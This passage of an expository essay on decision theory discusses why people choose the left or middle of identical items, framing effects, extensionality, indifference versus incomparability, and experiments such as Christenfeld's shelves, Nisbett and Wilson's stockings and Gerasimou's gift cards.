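These preferences don't conflict with the independence axiom, even though the two are described in similar words. The axiom is about outcomes of which only one will happen, such as what she gets if a coin lands heads and what she gets if it lands tails. The two cups are on the table together, so each can affect what the other is worth.

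### Left of what?

A woman who always takes the left of two cups could want the cup in a particular place, or whichever cup is on her left. Suppose the cups stand at the west and east ends of a table. When she sits on the south side, facing the table, the west cup is on her left. If she moves to the north side and faces the table again, the east cup is on her left.

If she wants the cup in a particular part of the room, she will still take the west cup, and we can represent her with just two outcomes, "west cup" and "east cup". If she wants the cup on her own left, she will switch. The west cup would then need both a higher and a lower utility than the east cup, so we have to include her own position in the outcome:

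| | West cup | East cup |
|---|---|---|
| From the south side | 1 | 0 |
| From the north side | 0 | 1 |

These are the matching cups again. No value for the cup added to a value for the side gives this table.

We could instead list only "the cup on my left" and "the cup on my right". Those two outcomes are enough to describe her choices so far. But if she likes the view from the south side, she may prefer the right cup with the view to the left cup without it, and we need all four outcomes to express that. She can choose among all four by deciding where to sit before she reaches for a cup, so her extra outcomes, unlike Maurice's, give us more choices to check her preferences against.

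Commenters on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* disagreed about a similar case. One described someone who would rather be in Alaska when she is in Boston, in Boston when she is in California, and in California when she is in Alaska. The commenter pointed out that a utility function can produce this behaviour, even though she will travel in circles, since it only has to assign more value to moving on than to staying put. Another replied that her preferences are no longer circular, because preferring Alaska to Boston means picking Alaska over Boston wherever you are. We could find out which kind of preference she has by asking her to choose between each pair of places while she is in Texas. If her answers are still circular, her location can't explain them, because it is the same for every choice.

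### Always taking the middle one

Some positions depend on which other options are available. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a man who always takes the middle one takes C. If someone removes A and B, he takes D, even though C is still available. Like the polite guest's choices, his violate contraction consistency, so no utility function over the cups can represent them.

We can fix this by treating positions as the options, but only if we describe them in the right way. If we number the places from the left, he takes the third place in a row of five and the second in a row of three, even though the third is still available, so he violates contraction consistency again. If we instead measure each cup's distance from the centre, the five cups are at distances 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the three cups are at 1, 0 and 1. He takes the cup at distance 0 both times, as contraction consistency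 requires.

A utility function that falls with distance from the centre represents these choices. It also predicts that he will take one of the two inner cups from a row of four. If he cares only about the exact centre, that prediction may fail, and we would need a function that assigns higher utility only to a cup in that position.

In *On rationalizability of choice functions*, Gaertner and Xu (1999) studied the habit of choosing the median item, such as the bottle of wine with the middle price. This habit violates most of the usual consistency conditions, both for removing items and for adding them. For example, if seven bottles are numbered from cheapest to most expensive, bottle 5 is the median of bottles 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 and also of bottles 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the median of the two menus combined is bottle 4. The habit is still completely regular, and Gaertner and Xu give a set of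 conditions that characterises it exactly.

A preference for the middle option can also have a reason. Xu (2007) mentions Confucius's teaching that a person should always strike a balance and choose the median. For someone who follows that teaching, "the middle one" describes what he wants, much as "the second-largest piece" did for the polite guest.

### When position is only a frame

Perhaps the man doesn't care about the middle and his eyes just fall there first. Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008) defines a *frame* as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects what a person chooses. Examples in the paper include the order of candidates on a ballot and a picture of a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue.

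In their model, a choice problem is a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. A choice function assigns one member of A to every such pair, so a person may choose differently from the same options when the frame changes.

One example, based on an idea of Herbert Simon's, is a person who goes through a list and takes the first item whose value is above some threshold. If nothing is good enough, she takes the last item. Suppose a plain mug is worth 6 to her, a striped one 8 and a spotted one 9, and her threshold is 7. If the mugs stand in that order, she takes the striped one. If we reverse the order, she takes the spotted one.

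An observer who didn't know the order of the mugs would see her sometimes take the striped one and sometimes the spotted one from the same three mugs. A utility function that gives 1 to both and 0 to the plain mug fits these choices, but it makes her look indifferent between stripes and spots when she values the spotted mug more. Anyone arranging the shelf for her benefit should therefore put the spotted mug first. If the mugs were identical and good enough, she would always take the first one, even though its position doesn't make it more valuable to her.

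Leaving out the frame can also make consistent choices look inconsistent. Salant and Rubinstein imagine someone who ranks x above y and y above z, and who takes the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. She sometimes takes y when the options are x and y, or y and z, but never when all three are available. No single ranking fits this pattern, although she follows a ranking in each mood.

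Like redescribed outcomes, frames can explain too much. Salant and Rubinstein show that if we can't observe the frames and don't restrict how they work, any record of what a person sometimes takes from each menu fits their model. They add conditions so that the model rules out some patterns of choice. One condition, which the moody person violates, is that if someone takes the same item from each of two menus, each under some frame, she would also take it from the combined menu under some frame.

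They also warn that a feature of the background isn't always a frame. A matchmaker choosing a husband for one woman might choose a different man for another. The woman isn't one of the options, but she affects the choice because the same man with a different wife is a different match. The model relies on the theorist to make this judgement, so we can't use it to determine whether a cup's position on the left is part of what the chooser wants.

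Position may matter more if it lasts beyond the choice. Someone who chooses a cinema seat on the left will spend the whole film there, whereas a candidate's place on the ballot makes no difference to how she would govern. A cup seems more like the candidate, since it stops being the left one when the woman picks it up, though she may care about having taken it from the left, which remains true afterwards. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, allow that a person's perception of her options need not be objective, so "a cup from the left" could be a kind of thing she wants. We could test this by having a friend fetch the cup for her. If she is disappointed to learn that it came from the right, position was part of the outcome. If she doesn't mind, position probably only helped her pick a cup.

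### Building outcomes from the agent's descriptions

Salant and Rubinstein take the list of options as given. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start with the agent's descriptions of her problem and construct the states and outcomes from them.

Blume and colleagues describe a decision maker who has preferences over instructions such as "if it is raining, take the umbrella, otherwise leave it". The condition in an instruction is a *test*, a statement that can be true or false. Her *theory* is the set of tests she takes to be true whatever happens. They prove that if her preferences over instructions meet certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities under which the instructions she prefers are the ones with higher expected utility.

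Their main axioms are versions of a condition called *cancellation*. In its simplest form, it requires that if two lists contain the same choices in different orders, a person doesn't prefer every item on one list to the corresponding item on the other. This still excludes circular preferences. Someone who prefers left to middle, middle to right and right to left would prefer each item on the list "left, middle, right" to the corresponding item on the list "middle, right, left".

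The theory does allow her to treat two descriptions of one fact as different facts. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from 1982, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group learned how many patients out of 100 would be alive:

| Alive | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

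Another group learned how many would have died: 10, 32 and 66 with surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 with radiation. In the first group, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of people would have answered differently after seeing the other version.

Suppose a person's theory includes the fact that 90 out of 100 patients survive exactly when 10 die, and the matching facts for the other figures. The two versions are then the same problem for her, so the axioms require the same answer to both. If her theory doesn't include these facts, there can be states in which one description is true and the other false. She can then prefer surgery given the first description and radiation given the second, and still maximise expected utility.

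Blume and colleagues take no position on whether it is irrational to miss such a connection. They propose measuring the effect of framing by the probability a person gives to states in which one of two equivalent descriptions holds and the other does not. They also stress that fitting expected utility theory means little by itself, citing Grabiszewski's result that, for a finite problem, preferences that are complete, transitive and satisfy one further condition always fit the theory for *some* choice of states. The theory gets its content from the meaning of the states and outcomes, so they want to derive these from the agent's own words.

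A description can also affect how likely something seems. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) compare two health insurance policies. One has a $500 deductible for surgery. The other lists the same deductible twice, for laminotomy (a back operation) and for "other surgeries". Both policies provide the same cover, but the second may remind a customer of an operation she had overlooked.

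In Ahn and Ergin's model, each event has a weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight of the events listed. Suppose "surgery" and "no surgery" each have a weight of 1, so surgery seems to have a probability of 1/2. If a longer list replaces "surgery" with "laminotomy", with a weight of 0.5, and "other surgeries", with a weight of 1, the apparent probability of surgery rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. A buyer may therefore pay more for an insurance policy that uses the longer list, even though her utilities for money and health haven't changed.

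Ahn and Ergin find the same kind of error in the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought that the chance of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was 2/3. He treated three cases as equally likely: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. Splitting the first case by the result of the second toss gives four equally likely cases and the right answer, 3/4.

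### Valuing one thing under two descriptions

The patients and the insurance customer both violate *extensionality*, the principle that we should value a thing the same under every description. Ahn and Ergin quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who called the principle "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable". On this view, letting the description matter is always a mistake, even though nobody can think of every equivalent description.

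The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disagrees. He accepts that many framing effects in laboratories are mistakes, since people often change their answers when told that the two versions are equivalent. But he is interested in cases where a person knows that two descriptions fit the same outcome and still values it differently under each.

His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who believes that the fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. He prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will *is* murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. They would form a cycle if we counted the two descriptions as one outcome.

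Bermúdez argues that people never choose between bare outcomes, because they always frame an outcome in some way, and each frame brings out different reasons. A person who faces a complicated decision ought to respond to all the reasons that bear on it. If that requires considering the decision in more than one frame, and the frames support conflicting preferences, the conflict comes from doing what a rational person should do.

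The usual reply is that a person who knows both descriptions are true should combine them and judge the outcome as a whole. Splitting the outcome, which worked for Maurice, won't help Agamemnon, because his two descriptions fit the same act, on the same occasion, with the same alternative. If we gave "following Artemis's will" a utility of 2, "failing the fleet" 1 and "murdering my daughter" 0, the sacrifice would have two utilities, one above the alternative's and one below it, and he couldn't use them to decide what to do.

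Bermúdez is right that Agamemnon would decide less well if he ignored either description, but it doesn't follow that he should keep both preferences once he has considered everything. He may have no settled ranking of the two acts, like Jane with her careers. He would then have a gap in his preferences and see one side of the conflict in each frame.

Bermúdez also applies his argument to self-control. Someone who wants a clear head tomorrow is tempted by another drink. At that moment she prefers the drink to the clear head, but she prefers having resisted the drink to having it. By thinking of abstaining as resisting the drink, she can do what she most prefers without forcing herself. Bermúdez suggests that she may value overcoming temptation for its own sake, or see it as a sign that she will resist next time. But these are further features of abstaining, so extensionality doesn't stop her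 from valuing them. If they make abstaining better than drinking, she overlooked them when she preferred the drink, and the new description helped her notice them.

Descriptions can also carry information. You may reasonably suspect that a coach who says a basketball player misses 60 per cent of his shots has a lower opinion of him than a coach who says he makes 40 per cent. The two descriptions then give you different evidence about the player, so valuing him differently doesn't violate extensionality either.

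Preferring the left of two identical cups doesn't violate extensionality, since they are different cups. The woman would violate it if she paid a penny for "the left cup" but nothing for "the cup nearer the window", while knowing that both phrases described the same cup.

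## What choices among identical things show about preference

A woman who always takes the left of two identical cups may prefer the left one, or she may be picking, which means taking one of several things she likes equally. Psychologists have studied many people making similar choices among tins, stockings and lavatory stalls. People seldom spread their choices evenly, but the position they favour changes from one study to the next.

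### The middle of the row

Nicholas Christenfeld reported six studies in *Choices from Identical Options* (1995). In one, he recorded which rows shoppers had taken items from since the last restocking on supermarket shelves in southern California where the same product filled several neighbouring rows. With three rows, 52 per cent of the items came from the middle one, compared with the 33 per cent we would expect by chance. With four, 71 per cent came from the middle two.

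He found a similar pattern in a California beach men's room with four identical stalls. The stall nearest the door got 22 per cent of the use, and the others got 31, 29 and 17 per cent, according to figures from the paper reproduced in a Skeptics Stack Exchange post. People also avoided the ends when they had to mark one of several boxes on a questionnaire.

People did the opposite when choosing routes. Given routes with the same length and number of turns, they avoided the middle ones and favoured the last, whether they were solving mazes, planning journeys on maps or walking around a campus. So a general liking for the middle can't explain Christenfeld's findings. He considered whether people were saving mental effort in both kinds of choice.

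The preference for the middle can also be slight. *People prefer the middle option* (Jarrett, 2012) describes experiments by Paul Rodway and his colleagues. In one, they showed 100 people rows of five similar pictures, such as five border terriers. When people chose their favourite, they picked the central picture about 23 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Position made no difference when they chose the one they liked least. In another experiment, the researchers pinned five pairs of identical white socks vertically on a board. People again favoured the middle pair and tended to avoid the bottom two.

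### The right-hand end

In *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a different bias, which they found by accident after failing to influence people with the smell of clothes. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent, which would be 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If every pair had been equally likely to be chosen, results this uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time.

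When the interviewers asked people to explain their choices, nobody mentioned position. They gave many other reasons, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have shopped from left to right, holding off on the first pairs they saw.

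These people didn't know the stockings were identical. The question implied that one pair was better, and they may have come to believe the right-hand pair was. Someone with that belief could prefer the pair for its quality and not care where it lay, like the café customer who didn't know both coffees came from the same pot.

The denials are also relevant to James Dreier's suggestion that we ask people which differences matter to them. The passers-by were wrong about what had influenced them, so we can't always rely on people to explain their choices. But position could have influenced them without their caring about it. If so, a person who said she didn't care where the stockings lay was right about her preferences, though wrong about the cause of her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the usual sceptical reading of the experiment: knowing one's own decision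 process is different from knowing what caused it.

According to Nakajima and colleagues, Anton Kühberger's group got mixed results in 2006 when it tried to reproduce the finding, and Arie Kruglanski's group found the bias with athletic socks only when passers-by were short of time.

Nakajima and colleagues found a right-side bias in Japan. In a campus cafeteria, customers could take disposable chopsticks from three adjacent bins. The researchers photographed the bins on five weekdays and had 13 students estimate how many pairs remained in each. By these estimates, customers had taken an average of 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right.

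The researchers then repeated Christenfeld's shelf study in three Japanese supermarkets:

| Rows of the same product | Times shoppers chose each row, left to right | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 620, 738 | 46%, 54% |
| 3 | 422, 476, 501 | 30%, 34%, 36% |
| 4 | 127, 143, 165, 181 | 21%, 23%, 27%, 29% |

With four rows, the middle two accounted for 308 of the 616 choices, exactly the half we would expect by chance. Christenfeld's figure was 71 per cent. Nakajima and colleagues say they have no simple explanation for the discrepancy. They mention that Japanese shoppers make shorter trips and more often carry a basket, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. They also cite two other studies, one in actual stores and one in a simulated shop, that found no effect of horizontal position.

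They think the right-side bias comes mostly from people using their right hands. Nakajima and other colleagues had tested this in an earlier experiment. They put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly to monitor them while they shopped, so that they would reach with the other hand. Each shelf in a mock shop held four identical objects, such as pens or pairs of scissors. Participants using their right hand took 8, 8, 22 and 62 per cent of their items from the four positions, from left to right. Those using their left hand took 63, 17, 13 and 7 per cent.

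So these shoppers had no fixed preference for the right. They may have preferred an easier reach, which is a good reason to take the nearest pen. That would explain why they chose from opposite ends of the shelf depending on which hand was free.

### Why the favoured place varies

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel first came across the problem in multiple-choice tests. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that people writing a single question tend to hide the correct answer in the middle, and that people guessing tend to look for it there. Both groups favoured middle positions over the ends by as much as three or four to one. She then expected diners to favour the middle of a menu, but another of her students found that they ordered a dish slightly more often when it came first or last.

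In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), Bar-Hillel explains how she reconciled these results. She asks whether people have to read the options one by one, and whether they are trying to match or outwit somebody else:

| Kind of choice | Example | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| No reading, no other person | identical cereal boxes | middle |
| Reading, no other person | dishes on a menu | first or last |
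| Cooperation | finding a friend without a fixed meeting place | the most conspicuous, often the first |
| Competition | hiding or guessing a test answer | away from conspicuous places, so usually the middle |

Boxes in the middle of a shelf get more visual attention and are often closest to the shopper. People remember the first and last items they read better than the ones in between, so dishes at either end of a menu have an advantage. Friends who have to find each other look for a place that stands out. People who are hiding something avoid such places, and people searching for it may expect this.

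Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, object to her account of the shelf. The middle stalls at the beach weren't the closest to the door, and people also favour the middle when they choose pictures on a screen, where reaching hardly matters. Rodway and colleagues think people assume that the best and most popular things are in the middle. That assumption shouldn't lead people to choose the middle item when every option is bad. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chose from three faces or three paintings. The left, middle and right items got 26, 44 and 27 choices when they were attractive, and 23, 28 and 45 when they were unattractive.

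Reach doesn't easily explain these figures, since the positions were the same both times. But a belief that the best things are in the middle doesn't explain why people favoured the right when the items were bad. That belief should also have made people avoid the middle picture when they named the one they liked least. Rodway's earlier experiment found no such tendency, though an effect of a few percentage points would have been easy to miss.

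The explanations imply different things about what people want. If a shopper takes the middle jar because she saw it first, its position needn't matter to her. If she takes it because she assumes the best jar is there, she wants quality and uses position only as evidence of it. In that case, she should stop caring about the middle once she learns the jars are all the same.

### Preferring an arrangement

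Some people seem to have preferences about where things are placed. Rodway and Schepman (2020), in *A leftward bias for the arrangement of consumer items*, showed 28 people pairs of products of the same kind, such as an attractive kettle beside an unattractive one. Each screen contained two versions of the pair that differed only in which product was on the left. Participants chose the version they preferred by pressing keys with both hands, so neither hand had an advantage.

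Participants chose the version with the attractive product on the left 72 per cent of the time, and 26 of the 28 chose it more often than not. In a second experiment, participants had to choose the arrangement they liked least, and they tended to choose the one with the attractive product on the right, as we would expect if they preferred it on the left. With the rows of five pictures, by contrast, the effect of position disappeared when the question changed from most to least preferred.

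To represent these preferences, we need outcomes that include the arrangement, as we did for the café owner's cups. But the experiment didn't measure how much the participants cared. They had to choose one version every time and gave up nothing by choosing it, so a person with a barely noticeable preference could give the same answers as someone who would pay a pound to move the kettle. In a third experiment, Rodway and Schepman found no effect of the arrangement on what people intended to buy.

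### Whether every choice shows a preference

Some economists of the Austrian school would say that a choice always shows a strict preference, even in the barely perceptible case. Many members of this school try to derive economics from the logic of deliberate action. Murray Rothbard, an Austrian economist in this sense, wrote that "indifference can never be demonstrated by action", because a person who was indifferent between two alternatives could not choose between them. On this view, a shopper who takes the third tin from a row must prefer it to the others.

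The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1977 that Austrian economics itself depends on indifference. According to its law of diminishing marginal utility, each further unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. Someone might spread her first pound of butter on bread and use a second for baking, which matters less to her. To count the pounds as units of one good, we have to assume she wouldn't mind swapping one for the other. If she strictly preferred one pound to another, they would be different goods to her, and the law wouldn't apply.

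*Choice and Indifference* (2010), a critique published in an Austrian journal, examines two ways of answering Nozick. Walter Block suggested that a man with a hundred pounds of butter is indifferent between them until he sells one, and that he comes to prefer the pounds he keeps when he decides which one to give up. The critique objects that this reverses cause and effect. The butter is as useful as before, so the only thing that could have given him a preference is having to take one pound off the pile.

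Suppose a mother sees her two sons, Peter and Paul, drowning, and she can save only one. She loves them equally and saves Peter. Hans-Hermann Hoppe says that she chose to save a child rather than none, which is a strict preference, but did not choose Peter over Paul. Similarly, a man walking to Hyde Park has to start with one foot or the other, but he doesn't usually choose which.

Hoppe may be right about the man's feet, since the man probably never thinks about them. But the mother may be painfully aware that saving Peter and saving Paul are different acts. According to the critique, what someone chooses does depend on what she has in mind, so Hoppe can't merge the two acts just because the mother ranks them equally. His rule would also make the number of choices she has depend on her preferences.

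On Hoppe's account, we would have to know whether the mother is indifferent before we could say what she chose. This is another problem for the Austrian view, because it means we can't infer her preferences from her action, as Rothbard wanted to do.

The critique proposes the standard view in economics, that a choice shows only that the person doesn't prefer any option she turned down. By saving Peter, the mother shows that she doesn't prefer saving Paul or losing both. She may love Peter more or love them equally. If she loves them equally, she is in the position of Buridan's ass, with an excellent reason to save one of them but no reason to choose one over the other. Economists can leave it to psychologists to explain why people in that position take one option and not another, as the studies of shelves and stockings try to do.

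### Adding a cent

A single choice can't show whether someone prefers an option or is indifferent, but a series of choices can narrow the possibilities. Suppose a woman has taken the left of two identical cups 20 times in a row. If she had tossed a coin each time, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. She is clearly not choosing at random, but she could still be indifferent between the cups and take the left one out of habit.

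We can swap the cups without telling her. If she now takes the cup on the right, she was choosing that particular cup, perhaps because of a mark we had missed. If she still takes the left one, she is choosing by position. We can then put a cuff on her left arm, or move her chair, to see whether she just wants the cup that is easier to reach.

If she keeps taking the left cup, we can measure her preference by putting money beside the right one. Suppose she ignores one or two cents but switches for three. The left cup is worth between two and three cents more to her than the right one. If we set the right cup's utility at 0 and count each cent as 1, the left cup's utility is between 2 and 3.

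We can check this by taking the coins away and charging for the left cup. If her utility for small sums is proportional to their size, she should pay two cents for it but not three. If she won't pay even one cent, we should doubt the first result. She may not have noticed the coins, or she may have thought picking them up was too much trouble.

A woman who took the left cup only from habit should switch for a single cent. It helps to try the cent on both sides:

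| | Cent with the right cup | Cent with the left cup |
|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent | takes the right | takes the left |
| She prefers the left by less than a cent | takes the right | takes the left |
| She prefers the left by more than a cent | takes the left | takes the left |

The first two rows are the same because the test can't detect a preference worth less than a cent. We could use a smaller reward, such as a 1 per cent chance of a cent, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to someone who values small sums in proportion to their size. By lowering the chance further, we could in principle detect any preference that an ordinary utility function can represent.

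Even so, choices between cups and money could not reveal one kind of strict preference. The woman described earlier will take any extra money, however little, and prefers the left cup only when the sums are equal. A woman who is indifferent between the cups and takes the left one from habit will make exactly the same choices.

### When a small improvement makes no difference

Adding a cent to each side in turn can also give a result that isn't in the table. She might turn down the cent both times, taking the left cup when the cent is with the right one and the right cup when the cent is with the left one.

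Write L and R for the two cups and L⁺ and R⁺ for the same cups with a cent. Let ≻ mean "is preferred to" and ≽ mean "is liked at least as much as". If her preferences are complete and transitive, and she prefers having a cent to not having it, her choices imply

L ≽ R⁺ ≻ R ≽ L⁺ ≻ L.

She would then prefer the left cup to itself, which is impossible. When the cups are identical, she most likely overlooked the coins. But people give similar answers about large and obvious sums when the options are hard to compare, and many philosophers think these people have a gap in their preferences.

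They use the *argument from small improvement*, which we applied to Jane, the electrician. She can't be indifferent between singing and being an astronaut, because a $100 bonus for singing doesn't make her prefer singing. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh attributes the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who presented it in 1974, though Savage had already used the idea of slightly improving one of two options.

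Turning down a bonus is not always a sign of a strong preference. Suppose Jane chooses being an astronaut over being a singer with an extra $100. This doesn't show that being an astronaut is worth at least $100 more to her, because she might also have chosen being a singer over being an astronaut with an extra $100.

Raleigh points out that the same argument can be used against transitivity. Attitudes like Jane's conflict with completeness and transitivity taken together, so we could give up either one. If we assume that her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between the two careers without the bonus, since she prefers neither. Because adding the bonus doesn't change this, her preferences aren't transitive. Raleigh concludes that the argument gives us no reason to reject completeness unless we already have a better reason to keep transitivity.

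Sometimes giving up transitivity does seem more natural. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar prefers no grains to a thousand, but she might be unable to tell either cup from one with five hundred. She then wouldn't prefer the cup with no sugar to the one with five hundred grains, even though she finds it better than the one with a thousand. It would be odd to say that she can't compare two cups of coffee when she just can't taste the difference between them.

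Another possibility, which Raleigh takes from Donald Regan, is that the person choosing between careers does rank them but is unsure of the ranking. If so, she should say she doesn't know which she prefers, and more information might help her. A choice between identical cups would be a useful comparison. If people ignore a visible dollar beside one of two cups they know to be identical, they probably aren't paying attention. But if they take that dollar and ignore a similar bonus when choosing between careers, inattention is a less likely explanation.

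### Letting people choose both

Experimenters can also let people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, did this with 141 people in St Andrews. He arranged six different pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20 in total, into 50 menus of two, three or four pairs, and people could choose as many pairs as they liked from each menu. He excluded three people who chose everything every time.

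At the end, he drew one menu at random for each person. Anyone who had chosen everything on it got one of its pairs at random and £2.40 in cash. Everyone else made a final choice from the menu, and got £2.40 if they picked something they had chosen earlier or £1.20 if they switched. A person with a clear favourite therefore had a reason not to choose everything, since she might get a pair she liked less, but someone who was indifferent had no such reason.

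When a menu contained two pairs, people chose both 16 per cent of the time. Gerasimou then looked for the ranking, with ties allowed, that best fitted each person's choices. For 100 of the 138 people, the best ranking fitted at least 35 of their 50 choices. Among 10,000 simulated people choosing at random, the highest number fitted was 25. Of those 100 people, 83 had at least one tie in their ranking, and the average was more than three ties among the 15 comparisons.

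Some of these ties may not be indifference. A person who chose two pairs from a menu of three could still decide between them later without losing any money, so she might have chosen both because she hadn't made up her mind. Choosing everything on the menu is better evidence of indifference, because she then gave up the final decision. But someone who can't compare the options may also be content to let chance decide, so even this doesn't prove indifference.

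Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, added a small reward for choosing more options. His 214 participants decided which of four paid tasks to do: addition, spell-checking, copying or a memory task. Most of them could choose several tasks, and a random draw then picked one. They faced each of the 11 possible menus at least twice, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of at most one cent that grew with the number of tasks they chose.

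Each version makes up for a weakness in the other. Without the bonus, an indifferent person has no reason to mention more than one of her favourites, so her answer may leave some out. With the bonus, she has a reason to list them all, but she may also add a task she likes very slightly less. If the two answers agree, they should contain all her favourites and nothing else.

The answers agreed on every menu for 18 per cent of participants, and for another 40 per cent they at least set consistent limits on what the favourites could be. More than half of all answers contained several tasks. Even without a bonus, only 15 per cent of people always chose a single task. Participants who had watched a video or practised had fewer ties than those who had only read a sentence about each task, so some ties probably came from not knowing enough, but ties were still common among people who had practised.

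Bouacida also asked whether people look inconsistent because experimenters force them to choose one thing. Letting people report ties didn't generally make their choices more consistent. Among everyone who could earn the bonus, 40 per cent fitted a complete and transitive ranking, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose a single task. The figure was 97 per cent among the participants whose favourites he could identify exactly.

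He gives an example of why ties matter in practice. An island has one pizzeria, which sells vegetarian, ham and four-cheese pizzas, and the owner wants to keep only one kind. Of the 100 customers, half like vegetarian and four-cheese equally and prefer both to ham, and the other half like ham and four-cheese equally and prefer both to vegetarian. Everyone would be happy with four-cheese. But if 40 of the first group happen to order vegetarian and 30 of the second order ham, only 30 people order four-cheese. The owner will keep the vegetarian pizza and disappoint half the island. Customers could order this way just because vegetarian was at the top of the menu.

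Other researchers have let people put off a decision or leave it to chance. Bouacida describes an experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer in which many people postponed choosing between a lottery and a sum of money, even though it cost them something. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, so these people probably hadn't settled what they preferred. In an experiment by Qiyan Ong and Jianying Qiu, people stated how much they would pay to let a random device decide. Bouacida takes a willingness to pay as a sign of incomplete preferences, but it could also come from a wish to avoid regret, as with the diner who would feel better about a bad restaurant if a coin had chosen it.
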